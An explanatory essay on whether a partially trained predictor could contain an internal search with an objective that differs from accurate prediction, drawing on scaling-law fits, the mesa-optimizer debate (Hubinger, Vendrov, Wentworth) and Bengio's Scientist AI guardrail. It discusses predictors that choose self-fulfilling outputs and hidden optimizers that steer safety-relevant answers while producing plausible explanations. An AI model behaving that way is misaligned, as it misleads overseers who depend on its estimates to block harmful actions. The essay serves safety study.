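# Could a predictor learn internal search before its training converges?

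## What does it mean for a predictor to stop short of convergence?

In machine learning, a predictor is a model that outputs probabilities, such as the chance of rain tomorrow or of each possible next word in a text. Developers train it by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that it assigns more probability to what actually occurred. Training converges when further adjustment no longer improves the predictions. Developers seldom train large models to convergence, because they stop once they have used up their computing budget.

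How much this matters depends on what the predictor is for. Some AI safety researchers want to build very capable systems that only predict, because they think a system without aims of its own would have no reason to deceive anyone. In theory, a suitable training objective has exactly one best set of answers, which depends only on the evidence and the starting assumptions. But nobody will ever run the ideal predictor that gives those answers. Even if it would be harmless, the predictor that training produces may not be, because some of its answers will differ from the best ones. The differences may be ordinary errors with no pattern, or they could come from a planning procedure that formed inside the network during training and whose aim only approximately matches accurate prediction.

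### Log loss and its single optimum

The usual training objective for a predictor is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what occurred, averaged over cases. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.6 has a loss of −ln 0.6 (about 0.51) if it rains and −ln 0.4 (about 0.92) if it stays dry. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Suppose that in conditions like today's it really does rain 70 per cent of the time. The forecast of 0.6 then has an expected loss of 0.6325 nats. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.6109, and no other forecast does as well. The general rule, for a true distribution p and a predictor's distribution q, is

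expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) is the entropy of p, and KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. The proof takes one line: write −ln q(y) as −ln p(y) + ln [p(y)/q(y)] and average both parts over p. In the rain example the entropy is 0.6109 and the divergence is 0.0216. Entropy measures how unpredictable the event is, and no forecaster can reduce it. Divergence measures the forecaster's own error. It is never negative, and it reaches zero only where q equals p.

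The same rule applies to language models, with one distribution for each context. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) writes their loss as a Bayes risk, the lowest loss any model could achieve, plus the divergence between the ideal model and the trained one. Both terms are defined for a particular context length. A model that receives only the last hundred words of a novel therefore has a higher Bayes risk than one that receives the last ten chapters, however well it is trained.

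So the optimum is unique as a function from inputs to probabilities, but more than one set of weights can produce it. For example, renumbering a network's hidden units and moving their connections with them changes the weights but leaves every output the same. More importantly, two networks can give the same output for every input but compute their answers differently, one by applying stored rules and the other by working through alternatives. Log loss depends only on outputs, so it is the same for both networks.

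This is why the exact optimum is reassuring whatever the network computes internally. At the optimum, a network that contains an elaborate planner must output the same probabilities as one that doesn't. Away from the optimum, their outputs can differ. The residual loss, meaning the gap between a predictor's current loss and the lowest loss attainable on its training objective, measures how far its outputs are from the optimal ones on average, but not the direction of the errors.

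### Too little data, too small a network, too little training

A predictor can fall short of the truth for different reasons that call for different remedies, and a toy case separates them. Suppose two fair coins are each tossed three times, and coin A lands heads every time while coin B lands tails every time. Someone who starts by treating every bias as equally likely should, by Bayes' rule, give heads a probability of 4/5 on A's next toss and 1/5 on B's. These are the Bayesian posterior probabilities, which follow from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset, and they are wrong for both coins. More training on the same six tosses will not correct them, because the error comes from having too little data.

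A network with a single adjustable number must assign both coins the same probability, and the best it can do is 1/2. This happens to be the true probability for both coins, but it differs from the posterior by 0.19 nats per toss. More training can't reduce that error, because the network is too small to represent the posterior. A network with a separate number for each coin can represent it exactly. If that network starts at 1/2 for both coins and its developer stops training when the numbers reach 0.65 and 0.35, its error is 0.05 nats, all of it due to too little training.

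Too little data can make the posterior itself inaccurate. The resulting mistakes can do harm, but they come from the evidence and the prior, not from hidden aims in the network. A small network or a short training run makes the predictor depart from the posterior, and a stray objective could show up in those departures. More training shrinks the gap caused by a short run but not the gap caused by a small network, so a network that is too small for its task remains short of the optimum even after it has converged.

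Measurements on real language models do not separate the causes as cleanly. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) divides a model's loss into the loss of an ideal predictor, the extra loss of the best network of a given size, and the further loss of the network that training actually produces. That last part reflects both a finite sample of text and a finite number of training steps. These two limits are hard to separate because a large model is trained on most of its text roughly once, so more training means more data. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built at DeepMind, made 1.24 passes over its main collection of web pages, 3.4 over Wikipedia and only 0.13 over its code during its full training run.

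Repeating the data on purpose helps to separate the effect of more training from the effect of more data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law for repeated text on models of 14 and 30 million parameters (adjustable weights) and tested it on models of up to 600 million, with up to 64 passes over the same text. An older rule, which treats the value of repetition as constant, did worse by roughly 40 per cent in relative prediction error. The value of another pass seems to depend on the size of both the model and the dataset, so there is no simple conversion between more training and more data.

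### Why developers stop, and how far from the floor

Developers usually know in advance how many processors they have and for how long, and they can afford to train a model of the largest size only once. The computation needed is approximately 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. A fixed budget therefore buys a large network with a short run or a small network with a long one. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses to the formula

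L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the floor, which should correspond to the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the loss added by using a finite network, and B/D^β is the loss added by a finite training run. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters (N) and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D), so the network term is 0.083 nats and the training term is 0.163. By this formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 nats per token above the floor.

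That figure needs correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the 2022 constants fitted them badly. Much of the poor fit came from rounding the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rest came from the fitting procedure, which had stopped before convergence because it averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them. The table applies each version of the constants to Chinchilla, with the columns rounded separately.

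| Constants | Floor E | Network term | Training term | Gap above floor | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| The same fit, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.97 |

The predicted loss is nearly the same in every row, but the rows differ in how much of it is unavoidable and how much a better predictor would remove. The corrected gap is about 0.16 nats, not 0.25.

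The most direct recent check supports the refit but gives reason for caution about the floor. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2 per cent, and that none of the five constants changes significantly between them. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Adding or subtracting a constant of up to about 40 million parameters, nearly the size of the smallest model in the set, moved the fitted floor between 1.565 and 1.897. If the predicted loss stayed near 1.97, floors in that range would put Chinchilla's gap anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.4 nats. The distortion is severe, and nobody claims that the real counts are so far out, but the exercise shows how much a residual loss depends on the floor, which nobody observes.

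Other work finds the same weak point. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the losses of six Pythia models, a family of openly available language models, with and without a floor in the formula, and the fitted exponent differed by nearly a factor of two. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) cites studies in which better modelling and optimization techniques mostly changed E and left the exponents alone. The entropy of text does not depend on the optimizer, so if those studies are right, part of the fitted floor is avoidable loss and the true gap is larger than the formula gives. The formula's additive form is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different law and compares it with the Chinchilla form on runs of up to 25 billion parameters. Constants do not carry over from one study to another, because the loss per token depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens.

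Although the formula is uncertain, it explains why stopping early is sensible. A network of 7 billion parameters could be trained on ten times as many tokens as Chinchilla with the same computation. With the refitted constants, its training term would fall to 0.03 nats, so it would end up much closer to the best it could do. But its network term would rise to 0.18, making the total gap 0.21 nats against Chinchilla's 0.16, so Chinchilla would predict better despite being less converged. Halving the training term without changing the network takes about 6.6 times as many tokens, and halving both terms takes nearly fifty times the computation.

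The formula describes finished runs, so it should be applied with caution to training in progress. Developers lower the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment, on a schedule matched to the run's planned length. A model partway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule ended at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues raised this among their objections to earlier scaling work. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) therefore fits its laws only to checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) taken after the learning rate has come down. An intermediate predictor, meaning the predictor at a training step before convergence, will generally have a loss further above the floor than the formula gives for the number of tokens it has processed.

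A gap of 0.16 nats means that the ideal predictor would give the actual next token about 17 per cent more probability, on a geometric average. If the error were spread evenly over all tokens, it would be hard to notice. But the same average is compatible with perfect prediction on ninety-nine tokens in a hundred and an enormous error, nearly 16 nats, on the remaining one. A predictor that went wrong by 5 nats on one token in a million would add only 0.000005 nats to its average loss. So a low residual loss does not by itself rule out rare but serious departures from the ideal, and a higher one doesn't show that the network is doing anything worse than predicting imprecisely. To learn more, we have to ask what kind of computation produces the errors.

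### Search, heuristics and whose plan it is

Search is a computation that evaluates several candidates against a criterion and returns the best one found. A heuristic is a learned rule that maps features of the input to an answer without comparing candidates. A driver who compares three routes by expected travel time is searching, and one who always follows the signs for the motorway is using a heuristic. Training is a search over weights that runs outside the network, and the question here is whether the trained network also searches. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues use the term mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, for a trained network that runs a search against a criterion represented inside it. This criterion, the network's internal objective, may differ from the training loss. They contrast a mesa-optimizer with a network of "highly-tuned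 heuristics", which they expected training to normally produce for many of the models of their day.

The boundary between search and other computation is not sharp, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is no general and precise definition of an optimizer. Read loosely, the definition of search would include every language model, because the network's last layer scores all possible next tokens. People worry about a more specific kind of computation, one that works out what a candidate would lead to, or how well it meets some standard, and chooses an answer on that basis. Even in this narrower sense, "search" refers to three quite different computations.

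In in-context learning, a model improves within a single input by using the examples it contains, while the weights stay fixed. For example, a language model given a list of number pairs that lie close to a line, then asked for the next value, may in effect fit a line to the pairs. Such a computation can be a real search over hypotheses about the input, with fit as the criterion, so it amounts to statistics done at run time.

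Modelling someone else's planning is different, because the options and the criterion for choosing among them belong to that person. A predictor of chess games, for example, predicts a grandmaster's next move better if it computes which moves are strong. If the record shows that the player is a beginner or is trying to lose, an accurate predictor shifts its probabilities to match. Much human text comes from people with plans, so computations of this kind would often help a text predictor. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require "a process similar to human judgment", and that a system able to reason about optimizers could probably reuse that machinery to optimize.

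The dangerous case is planning over the predictor's own outputs, where it compares the answers it might give by what would happen in the world after it gave them. The outcome it selects for could be as innocuous as an accurate forecast. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out that a forecaster that takes its own influence into account could choose outputs that make its estimates come true. For example, a published price forecast can move the market, so the forecast that looks most accurate afterwards may be the one that moved the market closest to the price it predicted.

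Planning over outputs is the only kind of internal search that makes a predictor's answers depend on their effects. Evidence that a network fits regressions in context or computes good chess moves shows that training can build search into a network, but not that the network selects its answers for their effects. If Hubinger and colleagues are right about reuse, though, a network that already models a planner may become one more easily than a network that doesn't, so evidence about the harmless kinds of search still has some bearing on the harmful kind.

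### Scientist AI

The question is most pressing for a proposal that depends on prediction for its safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argued that AI companies' pursuit of autonomous agents could end in an irreversible loss of human control. They proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities but pursues no goals. Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero is now developing it. Scientist AI would help human scientists and also serve as a guardrail. Before an untrusted AI agent acts, the predictor would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and surrounding software would block the action if the estimate is too high.

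*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design formally. The predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior that follows from a broad prior and a fixed dataset. The developers first rewrite most of their sources as records that somebody made a claim. For example, "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a named group said so in a given year, and the predictor still has to judge whether the claim is true. This should keep the system from merely imitating human writers, including their goals. Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it may reward or select a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers.

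This design requires a training objective that is zero at the posterior and positive for every other function on the whole family of permitted queries. The optimum is therefore unique across all those queries, whereas ordinary log loss guarantees uniqueness only on the inputs that training covers. Even in theory, the predictor may never reach the posterior, because the posterior gives some statements a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the trainable predictors can only approach those values. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken if the data are thin or the prior is bad. Their safety argument doesn't cover harm from such mistakes or from deliberate misuse.

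Fornasiere and colleagues describe both the start and the end of training as harmless. A randomly initialized network has no coherent goals, because pursuing a goal takes many coordinated choices that chance is unlikely to supply, and the posterior at the end has no preferences about outcomes. They see the difficulty in between, where optimization might produce goals. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues consider the same worry as an objection, citing the work on learned optimizers, and ask whether training can pass through "dangerous positive-loss Predictors" before it reaches the end point. A predictor used as a guardrail would let a harmful plan through if its harm estimates were too low on just the queries the plan depended on, and its average loss might still be acceptable. Bengio and colleagues respond by bounding the probability of such a predictor at every training step, under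 assumptions about how rare dangerous predictors are and how training selects among them.

Whether those assumptions are plausible depends partly on how a partially trained predictor works internally. On one view, a sufficiently capable intermediate predictor will probably contain a general search procedure, because a procedure for working out answers takes fewer bits to specify than the answers themselves. Training would correct the search's objective only gradually, so for part of training the predictor would search competently, but with an internal objective close to accurate prediction rather than identical to it.

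On the opposing view, training produces heuristics first, because each one lowers the loss a little by itself, while a search may not help until much of it is in place. A predictor that has not converged would then make many unrelated errors, which are unlikely to amount to the pursuit of a goal.

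## When does internal search pay for itself?

People who expect a half-trained predictor to contain a search usually argue that a search takes fewer bits to specify than the answers it finds. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued on these grounds, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, that training on complicated tasks may produce learned optimizers. They were mostly thinking of reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, but the argument doesn't depend on rewards.

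### From varied tasks to a short search

Some tasks need very complicated behaviour, but tic-tac-toe does not. A few simple rules are enough for perfect play, so a network that learns the game has no use for search. The best chess and Go programs that Hubinger and colleagues knew of used a hand-written tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with learned heuristics to guide it. The researchers put this down to the variety of positions. A search works out a move for the position at hand, while a heuristic fixed during training has to work in every position that might come up. Text is similarly varied, since most paragraphs have never appeared before.

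The next premise is that training favours compact solutions. Developers may penalise large weights or make parts of a network share weights. Training also seems to produce simple functions even without any penalty. A network of fixed size can hold only so much, so it has to use its capacity efficiently to lower the loss further. Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters, which hold about 1.1 trillion bits at 16 bits each. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens would take about 4 trillion bits even if the trained model itself compressed them, so the network could not store its training text and had to learn something shorter.

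The last premise is that a search together with its criterion is compact. Suppose a network must output a path through one long, complicated maze. Listing every turn takes many bits, while a general method for finding a path through any maze takes few. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it trained on only one. This works only where the task has some structure, so a network that learns random labels for its inputs gains nothing from compression.

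Hubinger and colleagues qualify the argument themselves. Good answers can be selected during training, which produces finely tuned heuristics, or at run time, when the network selects an answer for the case in front of it. In 2019 developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it, so selecting during training was generally better, and Hubinger and colleagues expected many models of the time to use heuristics. Reasoning models, which write long intermediate text before they answer, have since moved some of the selection to run time.

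### A break-even calculation

In a toy example with invented numbers, a predictor has to name the best first move in each of many puzzles, with four options at every step. A table of answers takes 2 bits per puzzle. Suppose a search routine, including its criterion, takes 10,000 bits and always finds the right move. The search routine is then shorter than the table only if there are more than 5,000 puzzles.

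The 2-bit figure assumes that the puzzles are numbered, so the table needs to hold only the answers. If the network also needs 20 bits to recognise each puzzle, the table takes 22 bits per entry, and the search becomes shorter than the table after only 455 puzzles.

Hubinger and colleagues put the same trade-off into a formula. They measure optimization power in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of possible policies (rules for choosing what to do). Training has a total power P, roughly proportional to the number of training steps, and must spread it over N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. It can spend f(x) of that power on building a learned optimizer, which then applies x bits of its own in every situation. The best choice of x maximizes

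(P − f(x))/N + x

In the puzzle example, building the search takes 10,000 bits of training power, and the search supplies 2 bits per puzzle. If P bits of training power are spread over N puzzles, each puzzle receives P/N bits without the search and (P − 10,000)/N + 2 with it, so the search is better when N is above 5,000. P cancels out of the comparison, so in this model a longer training run doesn't lower the number of puzzles needed to justify search. However, a run with P below 10,000 cannot build the search at all.

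Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that every situation needs a completely different policy, because that leaves a table of separate answers as the only alternative to search. Real networks can also learn heuristics that cover many situations.

If a set of heuristics takes 3,000 bits and picks the right move in 95 per cent of the puzzles, a predictor can give the move they pick a probability of 0.95 and divide the rest equally among the other three. Its expected log loss is then about 0.37 bits per puzzle. We can compare the procedures by adding the length of each to the total loss it leaves. This total is 3,000 bits plus 0.37 bits per puzzle for the heuristics, and 10,000 bits for the search, which has no loss. The heuristics have a smaller total than the table from about 1,800 puzzles, and a smaller total than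 the search until about 19,000. If they were right 99 per cent of the time, their total would stay below the search's until about 72,000 puzzles.

The compression argument is much stronger against memorisation than against heuristics, because a search is shorter than a lookup table but may not be shorter than a set of rules that are nearly always right.

Running the search also takes computation. If the first move is good or bad depending on what happens ten steps later, an exhaustive search has to examine 4^10, or 1,048,576, end points (leaves). The description length is still 10,000 bits, because it doesn't count running time. But a network may not be able to store the routine that compactly. If each of the ten steps needs its own copy of the routine in the weights, the search takes 100,000 bits to describe. Its description is then shorter than the table's only beyond 50,000 puzzles, and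 shorter than that of the 95 per cent heuristics only beyond about 265,000.

### Vendrov's objection

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) objects that the compression argument uses the wrong notion of simplicity. Human programmers look for short programs because their own time costs more than computer time. With no limit on computation, the shortest program for a problem is usually some kind of search. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to be practical.

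Gradient descent, the usual method of changing weights in small steps that lower the loss, works under different constraints. The network's architecture fixes how much computation each answer gets, and training adjusts the weights to make the best use of it. Vendrov imagines a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. For the ten-step puzzle, that allows 5 billion operations in total, or fewer than 4,800 per leaf, and less than a byte of memory per leaf. A search two steps deeper would have fewer than 300 operations per leaf. Any computation the network uses to examine bad moves can't go towards a better rule for recognising good ones.

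The objection, therefore, is that search takes computation the network could put to better use, and that gradient descent favours short programs too weakly, if at all, to make up for this. Vendrov contrasts gradient descent with evolution, which does favour short descriptions because a small genome has to encode the design of a brain. Hubinger and colleagues also noted that deep learning has no such bottleneck, since training sets each weight directly.

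Vendrov describes modern networks as massively over-parametrized, with far more weights than they need to fit their data. The Chinchilla arithmetic suggests that this is wrong for large language models, which can't store their training text. But this only partly answers him, because a network with limited capacity could use it for heuristics that are both compact and quick to run.

In the comments on Vendrov's post, a reader argued that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones do. Gradient descent starts at a random point in that space, so it would tend to find simple behaviours at every step of training. If that is right, an intermediate predictor is under the same pressure towards compactness as a finished one. Vendrov replied that gradient descent finds functions with a small norm, a measure of size, which need not have short descriptions. He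 gave the example of a model that is just a single square matrix. Some matrices behave simply, but a random one almost never does, and in general its shortest description is the full list of its entries. However, a single matrix is a poor stand-in for a deep network, and neither side measured how strong the pressure is.

Vendrov makes an exception for domains with few regularities. In randomly generated mazes, for example, no shortcut works reliably from one maze to the next, so search wastes little computation. Even a weak preference for simplicity could then be enough to favor search, and he expects a network trained in such a domain to learn to search. This corresponds to the case in the puzzle example where no 3,000-bit set of heuristics does well, so the table is the only serious alternative to search.

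### Wentworth's replies

John Wentworth answered Vendrov a few days later in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). He thinks people who doubt internal search usually picture a process that generates whole plans at random and discards the bad ones. Humans plan differently. Someone who needs to go shopping may first look for a free hour, then choose the shop closest to where they will be, without ever comparing complete plans. Wentworth calls a process general-purpose search if it takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan that does well on it.

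His first argument is that heuristics can be general too. A planner can produce one by relaxing the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. Without its walls, a maze's shortest path is a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line is a useful heuristic in the real maze. Such heuristics depend on the environment but hardly at all on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with most pairs of start and finish, and a person with little free time benefits from finding a free hour first, whatever the plan is for. A network could therefore learn a heuristic once and use it for many goals, which answers the objection that an efficient search would need new heuristics for every task.

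A good heuristic also makes search take much less computation. If it rules out two of the four options at each step of the puzzle, the number of leaves falls from 1,048,576 to 1,024.

The second argument is that search is recursive. To plan a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can first look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, the same kind of problem with a different end point. A routine that accepts any start and end can call itself on the parts, so a preference for compactness should favour a routine that can change its goal over one with a built-in goal. If the halfway position in the puzzle were known, the routine could run two five-step searches with 1,024 leaves each, or 2,048 in total.

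The recursive argument assumes that the network can reuse the routine. A network that processes many positions in parallel can work on independent subproblems at the same time with the same weights. But when one subproblem depends on the answer to another, the routine has to run twice in sequence, which requires a second copy in the weights unless the network has some kind of loop. The first argument does not have this weakness, because a good heuristic reduces the number of candidates at every step.

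Part of the disagreement is about words. Vendrov counts a process as doing more search the more candidates it compares. Abram Demski calls this selection in *Selection vs Control* (2019) and distinguishes it from control, which is what a thermostat does. By Vendrov's standard, a person who weighs a few dozen possibilities does little search. Wentworth cares whether a process can handle many goals, however few candidates it looks at. Vendrov also allows that gradient descent might produce goal-directed control, so even if he is right about selection, a network without much search could still pursue an aim. For safety, the number of candidates matters less than whether the network contains a planner that could work towards the wrong goal.

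### Charging for running time

Description length does not count running time, but other measures of complexity do. Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that output x of [ |p| + log₂ t(p) ]

Here |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it runs. A speed prior turns the same idea into probabilities, so that doubling a program's running time roughly halves its weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a speed prior as a distribution that gives low probability to strings that no program can compute efficiently. They proved that their version can still predict sequences whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length). In this setting, penalizing running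 time does not stop a predictor from learning regularities it could feasibly have used.

Kt hardly penalizes the exhaustive search, because it adds only the logarithm of running time. Visiting a million leaves takes about a million times as long as looking up an answer, which comes to 20 bits and moves the break-even point from 5,000 puzzles to 5,010. A penalty proportional to running time has a much larger effect, as the table shows for a rate of one bit per leaf. The last row assumes that the pruning rule takes no extra bits.

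| Charge on the search | Cost in bits | Break-even against the table of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 10,000 | 5,000 puzzles |
| Length plus logarithm of running time | 10,020 | 5,010 |
| Ten copies of the routine in the weights | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Length plus one bit per leaf, four options per step | 1,058,576 | 529,288 |
| Length plus one bit per leaf, two options per step | 11,024 | 5,512 |

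The last two rows show how much depends on good heuristics. When the penalty is proportional to running time, brute-force search is hopeless, but a search with a good pruning rule is penalised little more than it would be if time were not counted. A time penalty therefore favours heuristics over brute-force search, but not over the guided search that Wentworth describes.

An ordinary network fits neither pattern exactly. It uses the same amount of computation for every answer, so a search that fits within that amount adds no time, and a larger search is impossible. The only drawback of a search that fits is that it takes up computation the network could have used for something else.

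A penalty on the size of a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates without loops, comes closer to being proportional to computation, because every operation needs its own gate. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem cannot be a learned optimizer. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, had already asked whether such a circuit could contain an unwanted optimizer. He pointed out one obstacle to proving that it couldn't. If the optimizer is well enough disguised, no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem.

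In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Evan Hubinger (2019) argued that even a strict penalty on computation doesn't rule out search. For a few tasks of the form "classify this image, given these training examples", the smallest circuit is a table of answers. The table grows with every task added, while a learning algorithm does roughly the same amount of work on each, so with enough tasks the smallest circuit uses a learning algorithm instead. That circuit searches over models, and the model it finds could behave badly even if the circuit has no wasted parts, because the penalty applies to the circuit and nothing forces the circuit to look for small models.

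A commenter objected that the fastest program would have good answers built in and wouldn't need to learn anything. The commenter argued that people use machine learning to classify images because they can't write the direct program, not because learning is the fastest method. Hubinger replied that for finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, it is hard to see how stored answers could beat something like gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a lookup table would fail with infinitely many inputs, but still expected direct heuristics to beat optimization on any reasonably structured set of problems. Vendrov and Wentworth had the same dispute about networks rather than circuits. The answer depends on how many regularities the task has, so penalizing running time doesn't settle it.

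### What a short training run changes

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, stopping training early matters only if the run is too short to build a search at all. But it may matter even in a run long enough to build one. A compact procedure may reach a low loss from fewer examples, which would favour search when training stops early. On the other hand, a search may be hard to find through small changes to the weights.

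We can quantify the first reason with an ideal learner that gives every procedure a prior weight of 2^−K, where K is the procedure's length in bits, and predicts with the weighted mixture. The mixture gives the data at least 2^−K times the probability that any one procedure gives it, so the learner's total log loss over the whole training run exceeds that procedure's by at most K bits. If a 10,000-bit search solves every puzzle, the learner's total loss is at most 10,000 bits. Over 100,000 different puzzles, that averages at most 0.1 bits per puzzle, while a learner that only memorises still loses 2 bits on every new one.

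Compact procedures can be learned from fewer examples, but this applies to heuristics as well as search. After 5,000 puzzles, the bound on total loss is about 4,800 bits for the 3,000-bit heuristics and 10,000 for the search, and the heuristics' bound stays lower until about 19,000 puzzles. If good heuristics exist, a small number of examples favours them even for a learner that could easily find the search, and it favours search only when the alternative is memorisation.

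A large language model's training text contains far more than 19,000 examples from any common subject, but it may contain only a handful from a rare one. If each subject needed its own search routine, an intermediate predictor would be more likely to search in common subjects and use cruder rules in rare ones. If Wentworth is right that one routine can serve many goals, then examples from all subjects count towards the same 10,000 bits, and a routine learned from common subjects could also be available in rare ones. So whether search is general matters more for an undertrained predictor than for one with plenty of data on every subject.

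Gradient descent falls short of an ideal learner because it starts from one setting of the weights and moves to nearby ones. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned algorithm reachable if there is a path to it along which performance improves more or less steadily. They warn that a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all.

Suppose a search has four parts, which propose options, predict where each leads, score the results and pick the best. Rate each part from 0 to 1, and let the benefit of the search be the product of the four ratings. If every part starts at 0.1, the benefit is 0.0001. Raising one part to 0.2 doubles the benefit but adds only 0.0001. Now suppose a heuristic works alone and can eventually bring the same benefit as the search. Raising its rating by 0.1 adds 0.1, a thousand times as much. Gradient descent moves fastest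 where the loss falls fastest, so it would improve the heuristic first. Once heuristics have cut the loss from 2 bits to 0.37, a search can gain little more.

The product is a pessimistic assumption, because some parts of a search are useful alone. A network that scores chess positions well has a good heuristic, which is also the criterion a search would need. It could then add lookahead one step at a time, improving a little with each. A predictor of human text may also learn to evaluate options because the people it models do so. Larger networks may find more such routes, since Hubinger and colleagues expect a greater range of possible algorithms to make learned optimizers easier to reach. We can't tell from theory alone whether search is built up gradually or has to appear nearly whole, but experiments on the order in which networks learn can help.

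On balance, these considerations suggest that a predictor is less likely to learn search early in training where simple rules predict well, and more likely to where simple rules fail or where parts of a search lower the loss before the full search works.

### Loops, chains of thought and the Explainer

Several of the arguments against search depend on the assumption that a network can't reuse its weights in sequence. A simple feedforward network uses each weight once per forward pass, which is a single run from input to output through its layers. A loop of ten steps then needs ten sets of weights, and the network has to learn each set separately. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, apply the same weights at every token position, but in parallel. Within one pass, a later layer's output can't return to an earlier layer at any position.

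A recurrent network can run one copy of a routine many times, because it feeds its internal state back through the same weights. Every run also helps train that copy. In the puzzle example, the search shrinks from 100,000 bits back to 10,000, and its break-even point against the table falls from 50,000 puzzles to 5,000. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to favour learned optimizers, because it relaxes the limit on how long a computation can run before the network must produce an output.

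Language models get a similar loop from chains of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the model's next input, so a result from the last layer can return to the first. If each token takes 50 serial steps, as in Vendrov's imagined network, a chain of 1,000 tokens allows up to 50,000 steps. Little information returns on each pass, since one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. But a model can write down the answer to a subproblem and use it in the next one, as Wentworth's recursive argument requires.

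Scientist AI would have a loop of this kind by design. Its predictor can answer a query directly from the neural network, which Bengio and colleagues compare to fast, intuitive thinking, or it can use a second trained model called the Explainer. The Explainer proposes statements that might help explain the query, and can arrange them in a chain or other structure showing which depend on which. The predictor estimates each statement's probability, samples whether it is true, and then estimates the answer given those statements. The system averages the results over several sets of statements. If the query is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, for example, the statements could form a proof sketch, and checking the steps may justify more confidence than a direct guess.

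This is a search over explanations. The Explainer also works during training, when the predictor's estimates for the proposed statements contribute to its weight updates. When a source claims something, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true.

The Explainer could make a hidden search less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network gains less from learning its own optimization procedure if developers build a relevant one into the system. A predictor that can break a hard question into explicit statements has less need to do all the work inside one pass. The intermediate steps are in natural language, so people can inspect them. Bengio and colleagues expect that an agent's plan would show up in sampled explanations if it drove the answer and could be put into words.

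But the same loop makes search easier to learn, because a routine that helps with one statement can run again on the next without another copy in the weights. Bengio and colleagues accept that some of the network's internal representations may never appear in the written statements, and that an optimizer in the predictor's weights could in principle produce generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

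## Are undertrained predictors just collections of crude heuristics?

Theory doesn't settle what gradient descent builds first, but researchers can examine networks partway through training. On the deflationary view, a half-trained predictor is a less precise version of a finished one. Training first picks up whatever lowers the average loss fastest, usually simple facts about frequency, and adds finer distinctions later. If the developer stops training early, the predictor lacks some of these distinctions, so its errors lean towards the common case without serving any goal.

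Suppose one plan in a thousand causes harm, and a guardrail predictor has learned only this average. One plan in 100,000 contains a technical detail that raises the chance of harm to 90 per cent. Until the predictor learns what the detail means, it gives those plans a 0.1 per cent probability of harm. The mistake adds about 5.9 nats to the expected loss on each such plan but only 0.00006 nats to the average over all plans, so gradient descent will first correct many mistakes that are more common. This error is a hazard because it could let a harmful plan through. But it comes from not knowing what the detail means, whereas a search with the wrong objective would produce errors that consistently favour some outcome.

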